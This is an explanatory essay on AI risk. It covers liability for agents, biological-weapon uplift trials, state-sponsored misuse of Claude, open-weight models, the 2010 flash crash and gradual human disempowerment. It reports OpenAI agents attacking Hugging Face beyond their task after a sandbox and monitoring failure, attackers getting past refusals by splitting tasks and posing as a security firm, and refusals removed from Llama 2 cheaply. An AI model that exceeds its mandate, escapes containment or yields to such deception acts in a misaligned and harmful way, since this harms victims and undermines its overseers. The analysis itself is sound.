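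CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports Ferguson's claim that companies' own records show agents following the instructions people gave them. This is only loosely true of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told its agents to solve a set of hacking tasks, but nobody told them to break into another company, and a few refused to take part.

### Who is responsible for a "rogue" AI?

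As Ng warned, calling an agent "rogue" can let its owner escape blame. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word makes good headlines but hides important issues. In The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), Ng points to OpenAI's faulty sandbox and monitoring as key causes of the Hugging Face attack. Focusing only on the agents' goals may lead us to overlook who failed to contain them.

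We can hold people responsible for what AI agents do without pretending that the agents are passive tools. If a dog bites a visitor, its owner may have to pay, even though he never told it to bite. The same principle can apply to a company whose agent does something nobody ordered.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the maker and the user are different people. During the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, each company was running its own models. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He warned against punishing a developer because other people might misuse a tool with many purposes. These positions are consistent, but they offer little protection against a terrorist who uses someone else's model, because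 the maker may not be liable and the threat of punishment won't deter someone who is ready to die.

### Help for beginners in biology

Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll feared misuse more than autonomous agents, and Amodei considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

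AI models know a lot about viruses. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a test of practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55 to 61 percent for more recent models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. In their study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology tried to solve hard problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than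 the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them.

Solving a problem on paper is different from doing the experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants attempted five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

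Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help, predicting 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They also calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

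Small improvements can also multiply. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. If each chance is 40 percent, the total is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If AI raises each to 50 percent, the total is 12.5 percent, nearly twice as high. But an attacker would also have to complete many other steps, including some that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, and each additional step lowers the overall chance of success.

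The trial's biggest limitation is the age of its models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and confirmed that the models often gave incorrect advice, but found that models from 2026 were more accurate. So the beginners may have failed partly because of errors that builders have since reduced.

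A lack of laboratory skill might also hold people back, even with better advice. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory work depends on skills people learn through practice and mentorship, and notes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure out a liquid properly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Robots may also do more of the handling. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, we won't know how much inexperience still protects against misuse.

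Anthropic sees more danger from people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a well-resourced group could do a lot of harm without AI, so we can't tell from either statement how much the total danger has grown.

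### Attackers who already have the skills

The clearest case of serious misuse so far is a hacking operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at only about four to six important decisions in each campaign.

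Anthropic reported that only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. People still chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to check its account. A state can hire good hackers, so Claude may have mainly saved this group time and labour.

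Later models are much better at finding weaknesses in software. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, potentially to people who wouldn't use them safely. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it.

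### What builders can and can't control

Builders can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, limit the most capable models to customers they have checked, and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Anthropic's safeguards failed at first, but the company eventually detected the spying campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could do this because the attackers were using its computers.

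These safeguards are far from perfect. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot, said that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Its maker then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. The companies told the New York Times, according to SFist, that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both good and harmful uses. But a filter that blocked all such information would also hinder people developing vaccines.

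Builders lose most of this control when they release a model for anyone to download. Users get their own copy and can run it privately, so the builder can't see their questions, close their accounts or take the model back after somebody discovers a danger. Users can also change the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

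Builders can still take precautions before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data. The model didn't learn the material and resisted extensive further training meant to teach it, but it could still use the information if a user supplied it. This approach is better suited to a narrow subject like dangerous biology than to hacking, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be bad at helping programmers.

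Free models have benefits, since researchers can study them and no single company controls them. But because of them, restricting access to one company's models mainly delays access to similar ones. If Chinese models remain no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, as Amodei says they usually are, and Chinese developers keep releasing many of their best models for free, anyone might be able to download something comparable to a restricted American model about a year later.

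People outside the AI companies can use that time to build defences that work whichever model an attacker has. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also cites RAND's warning that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI, so several are needed together.

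### Could misuse end civilization?

David Manheim, who runs a research nonprofit, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that few people want to kill on a huge scale, and those who do rarely have the skills to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had the desire, the money and trained scientists. Its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its earlier attempts to spread disease apparently killed nobody. A competent AI assistant might have told the cult's scientists what they were doing wrong.

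Amodei fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of managing it in any year. The chance of at least one release in a decade is then about 10 percent. It rises to 13 percent if AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 63 percent if AI makes them ten times as likely. The trial's estimate of 1.4 was for single laboratory tasks, not whole attacks, but the example shows why a model that turned beginners into experts would be far more dangerous than the ones in the trial.

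Even the successful release of an engineered disease would probably not end civilization. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and European societies recovered without knowing what had caused it. An engineered disease might be worse, especially if attackers released several at once, but people today could respond with vaccines and isolation. RAND's researchers couldn't rule out extinction from a pathogen, though they found major obstacles to it. Ng says cyberattacks are a serious danger but won't end the world. He is probably right about a single attack, because people can repair computers and power stations, though many could die during a long blackout.

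A small group could also use AI to take permanent control without killing many people. Franzen, who doesn't expect AI to exterminate us, worries more that people will use it to oppress one another. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a would-be dictator has always needed, who can refuse to help. If the AI systems obeyed only him, people's refusal to help would no longer stop him, and nearly everyone could lose any say over the future.

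This kind of misuse becomes easier as builders get better at making AI do what its controllers want. Freely available models would make it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but they would also help lone attackers. Builders could instead train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. That would protect people from most customers, but a builder could still retrain the model for its own use, as could a government with authority over the builder.

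## Can many good choices add up to an outcome that nobody chose?

Yes, and it has already happened on a small scale. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that mostly did what their owners had asked cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. So the sixth premise of the builders' argument, that good choices add up to a good outcome, is false as a general rule. It is much less certain that such a process could permanently take power from people. That depends largely on whether governments and companies would still serve people once AI could do the work people do now.

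### Harm without an accident or a villain

People often sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that this draws attention to the last step in a long chain of causes, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's use of the system. Some historians think that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, though others disagree. Mobilisation timetables were so tightly linked that a government had to call up its whole army quickly or risk being too late. If the theory is right, the railways did harm while working as intended.

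Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They worry, for example, that AI could help a country find its rival's nuclear submarines. The rival might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, before its submarines were destroyed. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, and both governments might have wanted only to defend themselves.

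The situation can also cause what looks like a plain accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. These pressures are one answer to LeCun, who asked a year later why anyone would leave out the brakes.

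In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI by who caused them, whether those people formed a united group, and what they expected or intended. This gives six types, and the last column below shows which premise of the builders' argument would have to prevent each.

| Who caused the harm | Example | Premise needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No single group | Trading programs from many firms crash a market | 6 |
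| A group that expected little effect | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks out | 2 and 3 |
| A group that expected a benefit | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust one another | 2 and 3 |
| A group that foresaw the harm but didn't aim at it | A company keeps a profitable system that hurts its users | 1 and 4 |
| Criminals who meant harm | Terrorism | 5, or 1 if they built the system |
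| A state that uses AI as a weapon | War | 5, or 1 if it built the system |

Good intentions help most in the last three rows. In the second and third rows, builders also need skill and careful testing. Skill and testing are not enough in the first row, because each company can test its own product thoroughly without learning what everyone's products will do together.

Critch and Russell also consider a short version of the builders' argument, that AI is bound to be good for people because people make it. They answer with a story about companies that let AI take over management because it makes them more profitable. Firms that keep human managers can't match their prices and go out of business. Automated mining, building, freight and manufacturing companies then trade mostly with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. By the time people realise that these companies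 are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily.

The story is fiction and passes quickly over why the companies' owners would let this happen. But it doesn't need a machine that hates anyone or a builder who wanted the result.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

The E-Mini is a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. An investor used a program to sell 75,000 of them as protection against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

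A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can sell faster even when few buyers want to keep the contracts, though a seller with less than a tenth of the market might be expected to disturb it little. Volume also rises when other programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If they trade 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If alarm raises that to 60,000, it sells 5,400, even if hardly anyone wants to keep what they buy.

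Mother Jones' *what caused flash crash* (2010) quotes the official report on the crash by two American regulators. In about 13 minutes, one investor's selling program sold some 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. Over the same period, this investor and all the others who were selling for more than a quick profit together sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while similar buyers bought only about 50,000.

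At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the program went on selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. So a program that had been dangerous was fairly harmless a few minutes later, once market conditions had changed.

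Critch and Russell credit people with stepping in afterwards and reversing the damage. According to the regulators, a rule that people had built into the exchange beforehand halted the fall in E-Minis. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes another rule, which the authorities added in June. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it had to stop nationwide for five minutes.

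Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was in the market that day, later pleaded guilty in an American court to placing fake orders to move prices, though people dispute how much he contributed to the crash. But most of the damage came from programs whose owners were not trying to cause a crash and lost money in it.

The crash is encouraging in one respect: a simple safeguard worked within seconds. But everyone could see the price falling and agreed it shouldn't be. If people were losing influence over their society a little each year, they would have no single measure to watch, and many of them would be enjoying the benefits.

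### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes that slower process. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed people to do the work. That need gives people influence even when nobody asks for their opinion.

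Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues say that around 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and that the share has stayed near that level for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI could do nearly all the thinking that employers pay for, there might be few other jobs to move to.

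Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that wants a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to grant rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. *Rentier states*, which depend on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues say these governments can act more independently of their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

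Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without any healthy followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, and the posts became training data. People can now easily get models from other companies to behave like it. The harm was slight, and people spread the posts because they found them funny or alarming, so this is weak evidence that culture could escape human control.

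Each AI system in this account could do exactly what its user asks, so aligning them successfully wouldn't be enough to prevent the process.

### One clerk at a time

Suppose an accountancy firm pays each clerk $40,000 a year, and an AI system can do one clerk's work for $10,000. The firm replaces five clerks, saves $150,000 a year and lowers its fees. Its customers are pleased, and the owner gives the former clerks generous severance pay.

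If the country's wages total $600 billion, this decision removes one three-millionth of them. The owner may care deeply about democracy and still see no reason to keep the clerks. If she kept them, her rivals would undercut her fees, and she might have to close the firm and dismiss everyone.

Now suppose most firms do the same over twenty years. Total income doubles because AI is so productive, and the government takes 30 percent of all income throughout.

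| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 54 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

The government has twice as much money as before and could treat its citizens better than ever, but it depends on them less. Before automation, a general strike would have closed most businesses and cut off nearly all the government's revenue. Now the automated firms would keep trading, and the government might lose little more than a tenth of its revenue.

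People would still have their votes. But a government accepts losing an election partly because it can't run the country if workers stay home and soldiers refuse orders. As with an AI-enabled coup, that check weakens once AI can do their work.

The outcome may also be hard to reverse. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms save money immediately by replacing junior staff with AI, while society slowly loses the people who would have become experts. Students may stop training as accountants as soon as they expect AI to take the jobs, which gives firms another reason to automate. Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

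### Taxes and shares

The main economic objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the 180 units of profit belong to somebody. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, replies to the paper in detail. Its writer points out that people will own companies and land even if nobody will pay them to work. All income goes to human owners if AI systems earn no wages, and governments can heavily tax any money the systems do earn. The writer therefore expects power to end up with a few people, and sees little reason why everyone should lose it.

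In the same example, suppose a tenth of the population owns nine-tenths of the shares and earns a quarter of the wages. Before automation, everyone else receives 49 of the 100 units of income before tax. Afterwards, they receive 33 of 200. Their share falls from 49 to 16.5 percent, and their income falls by about a third even though the country's total income doubles.

If a public fund owned half of all shares and paid its profits equally to everyone, the same people would receive 105 out of 200, or 52.5 percent. So ownership could more than make up for the lost wages. (This assumes that firms would be just as productive with the fund as an owner.)

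Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this moves the problem to the state. People who live on government payments depend on the government, and whoever controls the fund gains power over them. They also cite an argument that ownership alone doesn't preserve power during rapid growth, since England's landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

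Neither point shows that the fund would fail. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay tax. If the comparison is any guide, people should set up such arrangements while they still have leverage. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that governments should pass a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them.

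Another weakness of rules that limit automation is that they cost money. A country that insists on human managers may fall behind one that doesn't, so the richest economies could be those where people have given up the most control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He complains that they include every feedback loop that makes things worse and ignore those that would slow the process. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička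 also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all drift to the same end, because their institutions are very different.

This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects AI to produce serious conflict, which could itself be dangerous. Resistance also works best while employers still need the people who resist. The writers could bargain because studios couldn't yet make good films without them.

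AI might help people act together. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a few governments and companies control the most capable systems, and that their leaders could each ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading. These leaders would also meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year if both keep people in charge of important decisions, and 1 if both hand those decisions over to AI. If only one hands them over, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each government does better by handing them over, whatever the other does. But if the two agree to keep people in charge, and cheating ends the agreement for good, a government that cheats gains an extra 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. It then benefits from cheating only if it cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before.

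That is fairly hopeful, but it assumes that each side can see what the other is doing and that one year of cheating doesn't bring a permanent lead. It also assumes that the advice is honest and that people want to hear it. The same notes describe how this could fail if customers choose AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies supply what sells.

*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that alignment researchers often put the problem off because they expect future AI to deal with it. They may be right that better AI will help, but somebody would still have to ask it the right question and act on the answer, at a time when people have less power to act than they do now.

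*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that today's institutions may not serve people as well as the theory assumes. If so, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less likely to notice and correct the loss.

### Is lost influence a catastrophe?

Handing control to AI doesn't have to be harmful. People often let others decide for them, and a patient who lets a surgeon operate is usually better off. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than human officials, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

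The most important question is whether people can take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It adds that depending on AI doesn't have to lead to permanent disempowerment. A country that lets AI run its hospitals has kept its power if it could replace the system after an election, but a country whose people could never change anything has lost its power, even if they are healthy and rich.

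If a few dozen owners and politicians kept control permanently, nearly everyone else would have no control, as after an AI-enabled coup. It would make little difference to them that the people in charge were human.

Kulveit and colleagues go further and say the process could plausibly end in extinction. Automated companies might outbid people for land and energy until food became unaffordable. They quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually gives up control in a way that kills everyone. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering all humans.

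Both figures are guesses, but the second seems easier to defend. People who own or govern anything would have a very strong reason to stop the food from running out, and extinction would follow only if all of them failed. Much less would have to go wrong for most people to lose their influence.

### What would show that it is happening?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and who or what writes the laws. A lasting fall in labour's share from 60 to 40 percent, for example, would be strong evidence that the economy needed people less. Researchers would also have to check whether elections and protests still changed policy, because a fall in labour's share wouldn't show that governments had stopped listening to people.

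Rising wages would be less reassuring than they seem. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, but they collapse before AI has taken over the last of those tasks.

Changes in how people use AI might show up earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with chatbots, expects people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the person in such a team mostly accepts the AI's suggestions, the work may stop reflecting her values, and the team can still win because it is faster. Employment figures would not show this change, because she would still have a job.

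Critch and Russell want some institution to assess regularly whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. Governments could start with something like a fire drill. A city that uses AI to pay out benefits could switch the system off for a week, with advance notice, and see whether its staff can still get the money to people. If they can't, the city has already lost some of its ability to stop using the system, even if the system has never made a mistake.
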